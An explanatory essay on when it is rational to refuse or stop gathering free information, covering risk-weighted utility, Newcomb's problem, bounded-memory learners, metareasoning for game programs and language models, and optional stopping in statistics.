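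Kops and Pasichnichenko used separate questions to measure *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of bets with unknown probabilities. Among participants who showed it, 77% kept the bet on the ball of unknown colour, compared with about 54% of those who were neutral towards ambiguity, so this dislike explains only part of the result. Participants knew the second ball's colour before their final choice. The experiment therefore shows directly that people valued a bet less after learning that colour, but it is only indirect evidence that they would have paid to avoid learning it. A later paper, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), reports that a wish to avoid complexity can't account for the results.

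### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* uses precise probabilities but lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three payoffs x₁ < x₂ < x₃, the value is

x₁ + r(P(at least x₂))(x₂ − x₁) + r(P(at least x₃))(x₃ − x₂).

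If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

Suppose a patient with r(p) = p² can take a standard drug, worth 10 for certain, or a new drug, worth 14 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. A free test is positive half the time. The new drug works for 90% of people with a positive result and for nobody with a negative one. The patient would take the standard drug without the test or after a negative result. After a positive result, the new drug is worth 0.9² × 14 = 11.34, so the patient would switch to it.

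Before the test, this means a 45% chance of 14, a 50% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of 0. The risk-weighted value of taking the test is 0.95² × 10 + 0.45² × 4 = 9.835, which is less than 10, so the patient refuses it. An expected-utility maximiser would take the test, because its expected utility is 11.3.

Yet the patient knows they would not regret taking the test. If the result were positive, they would consider themselves better off than with the standard drug, and if it were negative, no worse off. Refusing the test therefore conflicts with Savage's *sure-thing principle*. As Pettigrew explains it, someone who would prefer an option after learning that a proposition is true, and also after learning that it is false, should already prefer that option.

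Many people have preferences that break the principle. In the economist Maurice Allais's example, they prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Pettigrew shows that in one of the two choices, anyone with both preferences would rather not learn whether their ticket was one of the 89 in 100 that pay the same under either option.

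The dispute is whether an outcome that can no longer happen should affect a choice. Before the test, the patient judges the new drug as part of a plan that ends in a safe 10 if the test is negative. After a positive result, that outcome is no longer possible, and the patient judges the new drug alone. A defender of Buchak's theory can say that a cautious person should care about the whole spread of outcomes. A critic can answer that the patient refuses the test to stop a well-informed later self from choosing what that self rightly prefers. According to Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Buchak herself considers aversion to free information a serious drawback of the theory.

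### Looking inside Newcomb's box

In *Newcomb's problem*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose its predictions are 99% accurate.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by the payoff it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from it. The agent expects only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 from taking both.

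Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor has taken this into account. Skyrms points out that an evidential theorist will presumably refuse. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so it will take both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty. The agent therefore expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

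A causal decision theorist judges an action only by what it brings about. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so this agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and sees no value in either looking or avoiding the look. The blog post *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* argues for taking both by imagining a friend who has seen inside the box. The friend would advise taking both, whatever was there. The agent already knows this, so it should follow the advice without hearing it.

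Evidential theorists reply that agents who follow their theory end up richer on average. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that this shows little, because for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases. Weatherson describes a series of choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse than causal ones.

Causal theorists have another argument in a theorem that Michael Nielsen published in 2024 and Pettigrew sets out. The theorem covers theories that judge an action by the probabilities an agent has when supposing that she takes it. Under such a theory, free information never has negative value if and only if the theory belongs to a certain class of causal theories. Anyone who is sure that free information can't hurt therefore has a reason to reject evidential theory.

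Even causal decision theorists may refuse free information in unusual cases. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes someone would take without any evidence, and has put $1 in it. Another person offers the chooser a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. The chooser is sure to get the dollar without the note, but if they read it they will follow it and expect only $0.90. Nielsen's theorem does not rule out this loss, because it values the choice without the note at $0.50, the amount expected from either box separately. This leaves out the chooser's knowledge that they will pick the box with the money.

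Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that refusing to look in Newcomb's problem is not the worst result for evidential decision theory, because the agent there at least prevents a later choice that it now thinks is bad. In their own example, ignorance can't improve any later choice. A prisoner's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. If it is red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of how the coin landed. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

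If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the red light may be the meaningless one in the second round, so the chance is between 50% and 90%. An evidential theorist who fears torture enough will therefore pay, although paying can't change how the coin landed. Here the refusal to face informative evidence counts against the rule of choice. But Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed view of how to update when one doesn't know which round it is.

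### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

An agent facing Newcomb's problem would avoid the loss from looking if it could look and still take only the opaque box. One proposal is that an agent should be *updateless*, meaning that it should choose a policy before it has any evidence and keep to it even if another action later looks better. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version called *cohesive decision theory*, in which a person does whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the start of their life.

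An updateless agent can resolve to take only the opaque box whatever it sees. The predictor will probably foresee this too, so the agent expects $990,000 with or without looking. Choosing a policy in advance also removes the reason to refuse information in the earlier cases. The agent betting on heads accepts the bet after either answer, and the cautious patient keeps to the standard drug. As in Ye's count of plans, a free signal adds policies without removing any, provided that looking itself doesn't change the situation.

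Under this policy, however, the agent sees that the opaque box is empty about 1% of the time and still takes only that box, leaving behind the $1,000 it can see. Supporters reply that an agent with this policy usually finds the million, while critics argue that once the agent sees the empty box, keeping to the policy can no longer bring it anything.

Ahmed and Salow propose a different replacement for the advice to look before acting. They say an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational only when it is a way to do this. An evidential theorist who looks inside Newcomb's box takes both boxes whatever is there, and the agent betting on heads declines after either answer. The agent's action doesn't depend on what it learns in either case, so looking doesn't bring the usual benefit of information.

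### Expecting to misuse the evidence

Good's theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, but Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this. People know that they sometimes read too much into evidence, and even someone who never has might later suffer brain damage. An agent that allows for such errors can do best to refuse free evidence, even if it maximises expected utility and never actually makes the errors.

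In a case adapted from Neth, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. A small bet wins or loses 1, and a large bet wins 2 or loses 10. Without evidence, she can't expect to gain from either. If she sees the first toss, she should think that the second has a two-thirds chance of landing the same way. A small bet on that side is then worth 1/3, and a large one is worth −2. But Ann thinks there is a probability e that seeing the toss will instead make her 95% sure of that side, and that she will then choose the large bet. Looking is therefore worth (1 − e)/3 − 2e, which is negative if e is more than 1/7.

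This is a good reason to stop, because Ann doubts her own reliability and refusing to look protects her from a real risk. Removing the temptation would be better where possible. If Ann could rule out large bets beforehand, looking would be worth 1/3 even if she became overconfident. Neth suggests that the same kind of doubt explains why teachers grade papers without seeing names, why investors avoid checking their shares every day, and why some patients decline tests that might lead to unnecessary treatment.

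Neth also uses the example to answer theorists who reject rivals to expected utility theory simply because followers of those rivals may refuse free information. Followers of expected utility theory may refuse it too. However, Ann refuses because she might fail to follow her rule, whereas the worst-case chooser and the cautious patient refuse even if they are certain to follow theirs.

### Evidence that is hard to identify

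Free information can also cause problems for an agent that updates correctly but can't tell exactly what its evidence is. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 equally likely directions. A glance rules out all but the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Suppose the agent can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Without looking, it expects to lose 10 cents on either bet, so it buys neither. If it glances at a hand pointing to 53, three positions remain possible, and two of them are even. The agent then thinks an even number is 67% likely and buys the bet on even, which loses. A glance leads it to buy the losing bet at every position, so looking always costs it 60 cents.

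The agent can't correct for this. If it knew that its evidence was "52 to 54", it could work out that the hand was at 53, but it doesn't learn that much from a glance. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, so Good's theorem can't be a platitude if it depends on that assumption.

Another objection is that a glance would make the agent more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. This matters because looking does harm only if the agent gives the true position a probability below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys nothing. Above 0.6, it buys the winning bet and gains 40 cents.

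Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, finds a related problem with senses that can fail without warning. An agent is 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary red wood scented with sandalwood perfume. In Das's model, if the wall is white, the agent learns from the smell that it is sandalwood but learns nothing about its colour, so the agent's confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood rises to 0.99 / 0.995, or about 99.5%. If the wood is ordinary, the agent learns only that the wall is red, and its confidence rises by the same amount. If the wall is as it seems, the agent becomes certain. The agent's confidence therefore rises whatever the truth is.

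Suppose a bet wins 1 if the wall is both red and sandalwood and loses 124 otherwise. An agent that is 99% confident the wall is both values the bet at −0.25 and declines it. If the agent inspected the wall, it would value the bet at 0.37 or more whatever it saw, and would accept. It should therefore refuse to inspect the wall, because inspecting would lead it to accept a bet that it now expects to lose on average.

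Das concludes that three attractive claims can't all be true: that free evidence is always worth gathering, that evidence can include facts about the outside world, and that an agent should update by Bayes' rule. Das thinks this counts against the first claim, but a defender of Good could give up one of the others. Pettigrew reports that John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that three conditions are enough to make free evidence harmless on average: the evidence is true, an agent who learns something also learns that it has learned it, and if two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one implies the other. The clock example breaks the last condition because "52 to 54" and "53 to 55" overlap but neither implies the other, and the wall example breaks it in the same way.

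### Protecting a later self

An agent may trust its own reasoning and still expect its preferences to change. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that people who give too much weight to immediate pleasure can benefit from not knowing the consequences.

Suppose smoking tomorrow would give a person pleasure worth 4 and later harm their health by either 6 or 14, with equal probability. Today both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the person weighs them equally and would rather not smoke in either case. Tomorrow, they will count the later harm at only half its size. Without further information, they will compare the pleasure of 4 with half the average harm, which is 5, and won't smoke. If they learn that the harm is 6, they will compare 4 with 3 and smoke, for a net loss of 2 by today's weighting. If they learn that it is 14, they still won't smoke. By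 today's weighting, the information can therefore only make them worse off, by an average of 1.

Refusing is therefore reasonable if the person can't control tomorrow's choice in some other way. If they could make sure they had no cigarettes, they could safely learn the truth. They would also have no reason to refuse if the lower figure were 2 instead of 6, because learning it would lead to a choice that today's self also wanted.

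### When the news itself is unpleasant

Sometimes knowledge changes how good an outcome is. Schwarz describes someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. This reader should not look at a plot summary first, even if it takes no effort, because the summary would spoil the novel and make the biography the better choice. The summary is not a free signal by Ye's stricter test.

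Medical news can cause a similar loss. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of having inherited an incurable disease. Their peace of mind is worth 10 if they know they are healthy, 0 if they know they are ill, and 8 while they are unsure. A test would lower this value from 8 to an average of 5, a loss of 3. An expected-utility maximiser with these feelings should refuse the test if knowing the result would improve their plans by only 2, but take it if the improvement would be 4. Fear of bad news alone does not produce this loss. If the person's peace of mind fell in proportion to the risk, it would be worth 5 while they were unsure, and the test would not change it on average.

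## Stopping with limited memory or computing power

A signal that takes no effort to obtain may still use up limited memory and computing power. An agent with little memory may have to forget something useful to store a new signal, and an agent that thinks slowly may do better to act before working out everything its evidence implies.

### A learner with a few memory states

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied a learner that chooses between two hypotheses after a very long series of free signals. The learner can't record the signals or even count them, because that would take more memory than it has. It is always in one of m *memory states*. Each signal either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, according to a fixed rule that may involve chance. Its final choice depends only on its current state.

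Hellman and Cover found the lowest error rate that such a learner can approach in the long run. Let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses. Let γ be the likelihood ratio of the signal that most favours the first hypothesis, divided by the likelihood ratio of the signal that most favours the second. The lowest error rate is

[2√(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹) − 1] / (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1).

In the guessing problem, γ is (7/3) / (3/7), or about 5.4. If the two states are equally likely, a learner with m memory states can be as accurate as an agent who stops at a lead of m − 1. The learner's accuracy is 70% with two memory states, 84.5% with three and 92.7% with four. With perfect memory and unlimited free signals, it would approach 100%.

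The formula applies only if γᵐ⁻¹ is at least as large as the prior odds in favour of the likelier hypothesis. Otherwise, the agent should ignore the signals and act on its prior. For example, an agent with two memory states who starts out 90% sure of A gains nothing from signals that are right 70% of the time, even if they are free and never run out. An agent with perfect memory would eventually learn the truth from the same signals.

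### Ignoring most contrary signals

Three memory states are enough to show how the best rule works. Suppose an agent in the guessing problem can be confident of A, undecided, or confident of B. It starts undecided, and the first signal makes it confident of the state the signal favours. A confident agent stays confident when a signal agrees with it. When a signal disagrees, the agent becomes undecided with probability ε and otherwise ignores the signal. An undecided agent guesses by tossing a coin. The table shows how the agent's time is divided among the three memory states in the long run if the true state is A.

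| Chance of reacting to a contrary signal (ε) | Confident of A | Undecided | Confident of B | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.0% | 26.6% | 11.4% | 0.753 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 0.833 |
| 1% | 84.2% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 0.844 |
| 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.700 |

When the agent is wrongly confident of B, 70% of signals contradict it, compared with 30% when it is rightly confident of A. It is therefore 7/3 times as likely to leave the wrong side as the right one. Once undecided, it is also 7/3 times as likely to move to the right side as to the wrong one. Together, these factors give odds of 49 to 9 in favour of the right side for any ε above zero. Reducing ε doesn't change these odds, but the agent spends less time undecided, when its guess is no better than a coin toss. If ε is zero, the agent never moves again after its first signal and is right only 70% of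 the time.

Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2003), a draft of a paper published in 2014, studies an agent who doesn't know when it will have to choose. Before each signal, there is a probability η that time runs out. Wilson proved that if η is small enough and the agent has at least three memory states, it should leave the two extreme states with a small but nonzero probability. In every other state, it should move one step up or down after each signal.

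If η is 1 in 1,000, the agent with three memory states should react to about 4.4% of contrary signals when confident, and it will be right 83.4% of the time. If it expects a hundred times as many signals, it should react to only about 0.4% of them.

Wilson also showed that the agent never has a reason to depart from the best rule partway through. Since that rule sometimes reacts to a contrary signal and sometimes ignores it, the agent must expect to do equally well either way. It therefore loses nothing by ignoring any one contrary signal, although it would lose a lot by ignoring them all.

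### Why early signals count for more

An agent that follows this rule can look stubborn. Suppose the first signal points to A and the next ten all point to B. An agent with perfect memory would be more than 99.9% sure of B. The agent with three memory states has a 64% chance of still being confident of A, because it may have ignored all ten contrary signals. If the signal for A had come last instead of first, this agent would almost certainly be confident of B.

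Wilson compares this to the common belief that first impressions matter. But in a long enough series of signals, the agent leaves its first position, and after that the most recent signals have more influence than the earliest ones.

The same evidence can also make two people disagree more. In an example with four memory states, numbered from 1 (most confident of A) to 4 (most confident of B), one person starts in 2 and another in 3. Both see a signal for A and then two for B. The first person moves to 1 after the first signal and will probably ignore the other two. The second moves to 2, then 3, then 4. Each ends up more convinced of the view they already favoured. Wilson relates this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly all became more certain of their original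 opinions.

The theory shows that making good use of a poor memory can lead to such behaviour, but not that this is why the people in the experiment behaved this way.

Limited memory also affects which kinds of signal are worth noticing. Wilson finds that when signals differ in strength and the agent expects a very long series, it should ignore all but the strongest signal in each direction.

Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, studies signals that are almost conclusive. Suppose an inspector assumes that a machine is sound unless a test reveals a crack. If a crack proves that the machine is faulty, the inspector needs only two memory states, to record whether a test has found a crack. But suppose a test very occasionally reports a crack in a sound machine. Hu proves that an agent with at least three memory states should still ignore every signal after a reported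 crack, provided that false reports are rare enough and its prior doesn't already favour a fault too strongly. An inspector who gets a false report will therefore keep judging a sound machine faulty, however many clean tests follow.

This is consistent with Wilson's result that the agent should never shut out contrary signals completely, because the two results apply to different conditions. Wilson keeps the accuracy of the signals fixed and lets their expected number grow, so misleading ones are bound to appear. In Hu's model, false reports become rarer while the expected number of signals stays fixed, until the agent is unlikely to receive a false report before it has to choose.

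### Choosing which signal to remember

In *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, Jehiel and Steiner (2019) consider an agent that can draw as many free signals as it likes but remembers only the latest one. After each signal, it either acts or forgets the signal and draws another.

In their example, an investment pays 1 in a good economy and loses 2 in a bad one. The two are equally likely, and each signal is right 90% of the time. An agent who acts on the first signal, investing only if it is good, has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.35.

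Suppose the first signal is good. Investing immediately has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If the agent instead waits for a second signal and acts on that alone, having forgotten the first, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.79. Waiting is better because the agent still invests after a second good signal, but after a bad one it avoids an investment that two conflicting signals would not justify.

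The agent shouldn't discard every good signal, because then it would never invest. By Jehiel and Steiner's formula, it should discard 35% of the good signals and act on every bad one, which raises its expected payoff to 0.36. With this rule, an agent who is about to invest expects 0.78 whether it invests or starts again. Jehiel and Steiner prove that under the best rule, the agent is always indifferent between taking the recommended action and running the whole process again.

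The gain from discarding signals can be much larger. Suppose the risk of an accident on a flight is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, with equal probability, and the agent must guess which from memory of a single flight. Nearly every flight is uneventful, so an agent that acts on the first one is right barely more than half the time. If it instead acts on any accident it sees but on only about one in 316,000 uneventful flights, it is right 76% of the time. This works because an accident is much better evidence about the risk than a safe landing, though an observer might think the agent was obsessed with accidents.

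The same reasoning can produce *confirmation bias*, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An agent in the guessing problem who starts out 60% sure of A should act on every signal for A but discard 40% of the signals for B. This raises its accuracy from 70% to 71%. The agent is then right 80% of the time in state A but only 58% of the time in state B.

Slow choices are also less accurate under this rule, because a long delay suggests that the agent keeps seeing signals for B, and it makes more mistakes when the state is B. Choices after one signal are right 72% of the time, and choices after three signals 64% of the time. By contrast, an agent with perfect memory that waits for a fixed lead is equally accurate however long it takes.

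### Shutting out a biased sender

An agent that is always open to new signals is vulnerable to someone who decides when the signals end. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) studies a sender who knows the true state and a receiver with limited memory. For example, a drug company knows whether its drug works and wants approval either way, while a regulator wants to approve only a drug that works. The company can't fake or hide trial results, but it can stop running trials whenever it likes.

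Suppose the drug is equally likely to work or not, and each trial points to the truth 70% of the time. A regulator who followed Wilson's rule with three memory states would approve every drug, and so be right only half the time. The company would keep running trials until the regulator was confident that the drug worked, and then stop. This would eventually happen even with a useless drug, because some trials give misleading results and the regulator never rules out a change of mind.

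To prevent this, the regulator can make both confident memory states final and reject the drug if trials end in any other state. The company then has no reason to stop early, because doing so would guarantee rejection. With three memory states, the first trial determines the decision, and the regulator is right 70% of the time. Liu and Miao prove that no rule with three memory states does better. More generally, they find that protecting against the sender uses up exactly one memory state.

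| Memory states | Best accuracy with a neutral source | Best accuracy with a biased sender |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.927 |

With five memory states, the regulator starts in the middle, two steps from a final decision on either side. If it took the last step whenever a trial supported it, it would decide once one side led by two trials and be right 84.5% of the time. It does better to take the last step after only a small share of supporting trials but always step back after a contrary one, because a regulator about to make a mistake is then likely to see contrary evidence before it decides. If it takes the last step after 10% of supporting trials, its accuracy rises to 91.5%, and as this share falls towards zero, its accuracy approaches 92.7%. At exactly zero, it would never decide.

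Because the last step depends on chance, two regulators who follow the same rule and see the same trials can reach opposite decisions. Neither will reconsider, even though more trials could reveal a mistake.

In this model, waiting carries no penalty, and the sender, unlike a website that sells advertising, gains nothing from keeping the receiver's attention longer. The receiver stops listening only to keep the sender from choosing when the decision is made. The result holds only if the receiver can commit to a rule that the sender knows in advance.

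### Thinking as information gathering

Even an agent that remembers all its evidence may not have worked out what the evidence implies. A chess player can see every piece on the board and still not know the best move. Further thought can change the player's estimate of each move without revealing anything new about the board.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as a kind of signal. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. Unlike the value of information, this measure includes the cost. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

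Suppose a chess program estimates that move X wins 60% of the time and move Y 50%. A deeper look at Y will change its estimate for Y to 70% or 30%, with equal probability. Half the time, the program will switch to Y and raise its estimated chance of winning by 10 percentage points, so the look adds 5 points on average, before accounting for the computing power it uses. Like any other signal, the look would be worth nothing if it couldn't change the program's choice.

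Calculating the full value of a computation is usually impractical, because it depends on every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) used the *single-step assumption*, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This is the one-step rule applied to thinking. They acknowledged that the assumption is untenable in general. Even so, their Othello-playing program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer of them.

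### Computations that look worthless alone

Like the one-step rule, the single-step assumption tends to make a program stop too early. Suppose a program has established that move X wins half the time. It has no information about move Y, so it treats every winning rate for Y from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can estimate Y's rate by simulating games that begin with Y.

If the first simulated game is a loss, the program's estimate for Y falls to 1/3. A win in the next simulation would raise it only to 1/2, the same as for X, so one more simulation has no value alone and the program stops. But the next two simulations have a 1/6 chance of both being wins, which would raise the estimate for Y to 3/5, and switching to Y would then gain 0.1. Simulating once more, and again after a win, therefore has an expected gain of 0.1/6, or about 0.017. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005, this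 plan reduces it by about 0.007 on average, which is less than the expected gain, so the program should continue.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, developed a theory for choosing which simulations to run. Many game programs used methods designed for *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps the winnings from every play. Hay and colleagues argued that bandit problems are a poor model of thinking because a simulated win earns nothing. A program gains nothing by simulating a move it is already certain to choose, whereas a gambler who has found the best machine should keep playing it. Their approximate rules outperformed bandit methods in single decisions and in Go.

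Hay and colleagues also proved the first limits on how many simulations the best policy will run in certain cases. The guessing problem shows why such limits exist. Even certainty would raise an undecided agent's expected payoff by only 0.5, so if each signal reduces the payoff by 0.02, no sensible plan gathers more than 25 signals on average. However, the researchers showed by counterexample that the best policy does not always reach a decision. In the guessing problem, for example, the signals could keep cancelling out forever, although the probability of this is zero.

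### Deciding how long to decide

When an agent calculates whether to keep thinking, that calculation also uses computing power. The agent could first calculate whether doing so is worthwhile, but the same question would arise about this earlier calculation, and so on without end.

One response is to make a quick, rough estimate of the value of further computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes two extremes: choosing computations at random, which takes almost no effort but works worst, and finding the best possible sequence, which is intractable. Short-sighted estimates like Russell and Wefald's lie between these extremes, and in planning problems they have done better than no method at all.

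Another response is to work out the stopping rule in advance. In the guessing problem at a price of 0.02, the one-step rule earns 0.680 and the best rule earns 0.799. If working out the best rule takes effort equivalent to losing 1 unit of earnings, it is worthwhile only for an agent who faces the problem at least nine times. Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, took this approach with the board game Hex, training a program to choose which positions to examine. The learned policies outperformed a standard method when the program could perform only a small number of computations.

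In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for a machine because no machine can meet it. They proposed a standard called *bounded optimality*, which judges a program as a whole by whether any other program would do better on the same machine. This ends the regress because the program doesn't have to justify each decision to stop while it is running. A good program may stop too early in some cases if avoiding those errors would slow it down everywhere else. Wilson's agent meets a similar standard because it follows the best rule its memory allows, even when that rule leads it to ignore ten contrary signals in a row.

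### Confidence and value in language models

Language models often write out reasoning steps before they answer, and each step takes time and computing power. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's idea to these models. The right amount of reasoning depends on the problem, just as people should avoid a sudden obstacle on the road without deliberating but think carefully about how to invest for retirement.

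A simpler rule is to stop as soon as the agent's confidence in its answer reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. In the guessing problem with 70% signals at 0.02 each, this is the best possible rule, because the agent first becomes 90% confident at a lead of three, which is the best point to stop. But if the signals are right only 60% of the time, the agent needs a lead of six to become 90% confident, which takes about 25 signals on average. Its expected payoff after costs is then 0.42, less than the 0.5 it would get by guessing at once. An agent that weighed the value of further signals against their cost would stop at a lead of two, when it was only 69% confident, and its expected payoff would be 0.62.

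A language model can face the same difficulty. Suppose it answers two questions and is 60% confident in each answer. One answer depends on a fact it never learned, so more reasoning won't help, although looking up a document might. The other depends on a half-finished calculation that a few more steps would settle. A rule based only on confidence treats the two cases alike. To tell them apart, the model has to estimate how likely the next step is to change its answer for the better.

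Estimating the value of more information still requires accurate confidence. A model that is 95% confident in its answer will estimate that even perfect information could raise its chance of being right by only 0.05. If its answers at that confidence are right only 70% of the time, perfect information would raise that chance by 0.30, and the model will stop too early under either rule.

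## Checking what an early sample can support

When an agent stops because the evidence has become convincing, the sample size depends on the evidence. Such a sample can support a choice and still give a misleading measurement.

### The same belief from different samples

Suppose two agents in the guessing problem each stop at a lead of three, which is the best stopping point when signals cost 0.02. One sees three signals for A and none for B, while the other sees nine for A and six for B. Only the lead matters, so both agents are 92.7% sure of A and their choices are equally reliable, even though the second agent saw six signals for B.

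The samples are much less useful for measuring how accurate the signals are. If both agents assume A is true and count the signals that agree, one estimates an accuracy of 100% and the other 60%, while the actual accuracy is 70%.

Averaging over many agents doesn't remove these errors. An agent stops after three unanimous signals 37% of the time, and an agent that stops later still has three more signals for the chosen state than for the other. On average, 82% of the signals in a sample favour the state the agent chooses. Someone who later learned the true state and calculated the share of correct signals in each sample would still get an average of 77%.

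Pooling the signals instead of averaging the agents' percentages removes the bias. An agent buys 6.41 signals on average, and 4.48 of them are right, which is 70%. The unanimous samples exaggerate the accuracy, but they are short, so they have less weight in the pool.

The two agents are equally sure of A only because they know how accurate the signals are. Suppose instead that the accuracy is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. After three signals for A and none against, an agent should be 91% sure of A. After nine for and six against, it should be only 80% sure, because such an even split suggests that the signals are weak. An agent that misjudges the accuracy can then make a bad choice.

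### The dispute over optional stopping

*Optional stopping* means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. Statisticians disagree about whether it changes what the results show.

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead with repeated use, might calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the coin is fair. If the researcher planned to toss 12 times, the probability of at least nine heads is 7.3%. If the researcher planned to stop at the third tail, the probability of needing at least 12 tosses is 3.3%. By the usual 5% standard, the same tosses count against a fair coin only under the second plan.

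Bayesians reply that the plan is irrelevant. The probability of seeing certain data and then stopping is

P(data | state) × P(stop | data).

The researcher decides whether to stop based only on the data, so the second factor is the same in every state. It cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves the posterior unchanged. This argument fails if the researcher has other information about the state, because the decision to stop is then a signal too.

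Frequentists answer that repeated testing produces false positives. If a treatment has no effect, a researcher who tests once at the 5% level will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. One who tests at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will do so about 14% of the time. With ten tests the rate is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson calculated that requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each of the ten tests would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

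If a researcher can keep adding data and retesting without limit, a false positive is certain. The test compares the observed effect with the size of a typical random fluctuation. That size shrinks as data accumulate, so a fluctuation large enough to pass the test can always occur later, and the researcher can continue until one does.

### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether a Bayesian could do the same thing by designing an experiment that was sure to end with strong support for a chosen hypothesis. They proved that this is impossible under fairly general conditions. An agent's current probability for a hypothesis must equal its expected future probability. If the current probability is p, the agent must therefore think the chance of ever reaching a higher probability q is at most p/q.

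In the guessing problem, suppose an agent wants to conclude that A is true and won't stop until A leads by three. It will certainly succeed if A is true. If B is true, it will succeed with probability (3/7)³, or 7.9%, and otherwise keep gathering signals forever. If A and B are equally likely at the start, its overall chance of success is 54%, which equals 0.5 / 0.927.

The theorem requires the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to add up in the ordinary way. Some Bayesians use *improper* priors, which break this rule by spreading belief evenly over an infinite range. If the unknown quantity is the average of normally distributed data, such a prior gives the same 95% intervals as the standard frequentist method. Someone who keeps recomputing the interval as data arrive is certain to eventually get one that excludes the true value.

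The frequentist's concern about false positives also has an answer when the two hypotheses are fully specified. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it with a gambler who starts with $1 and makes bets that would be fair if the hypothesis under test were true. Fair bets can't raise the gambler's average wealth, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The likelihood ratio against a hypothesis behaves like the gambler's money. A researcher who rejects the hypothesis only when the ratio reaches 20 will therefore wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, however often they check the data.

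*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports 10,000 simulations of this rule with a fair coin. The researchers checked the ratio continuously for up to 500 tosses and wrongly rejected fairness in 4.2% of the simulations. When they instead fitted the rival hypothesis to the data, as if the gambler chose the bets after seeing the results, the rate rose to 22.5%.

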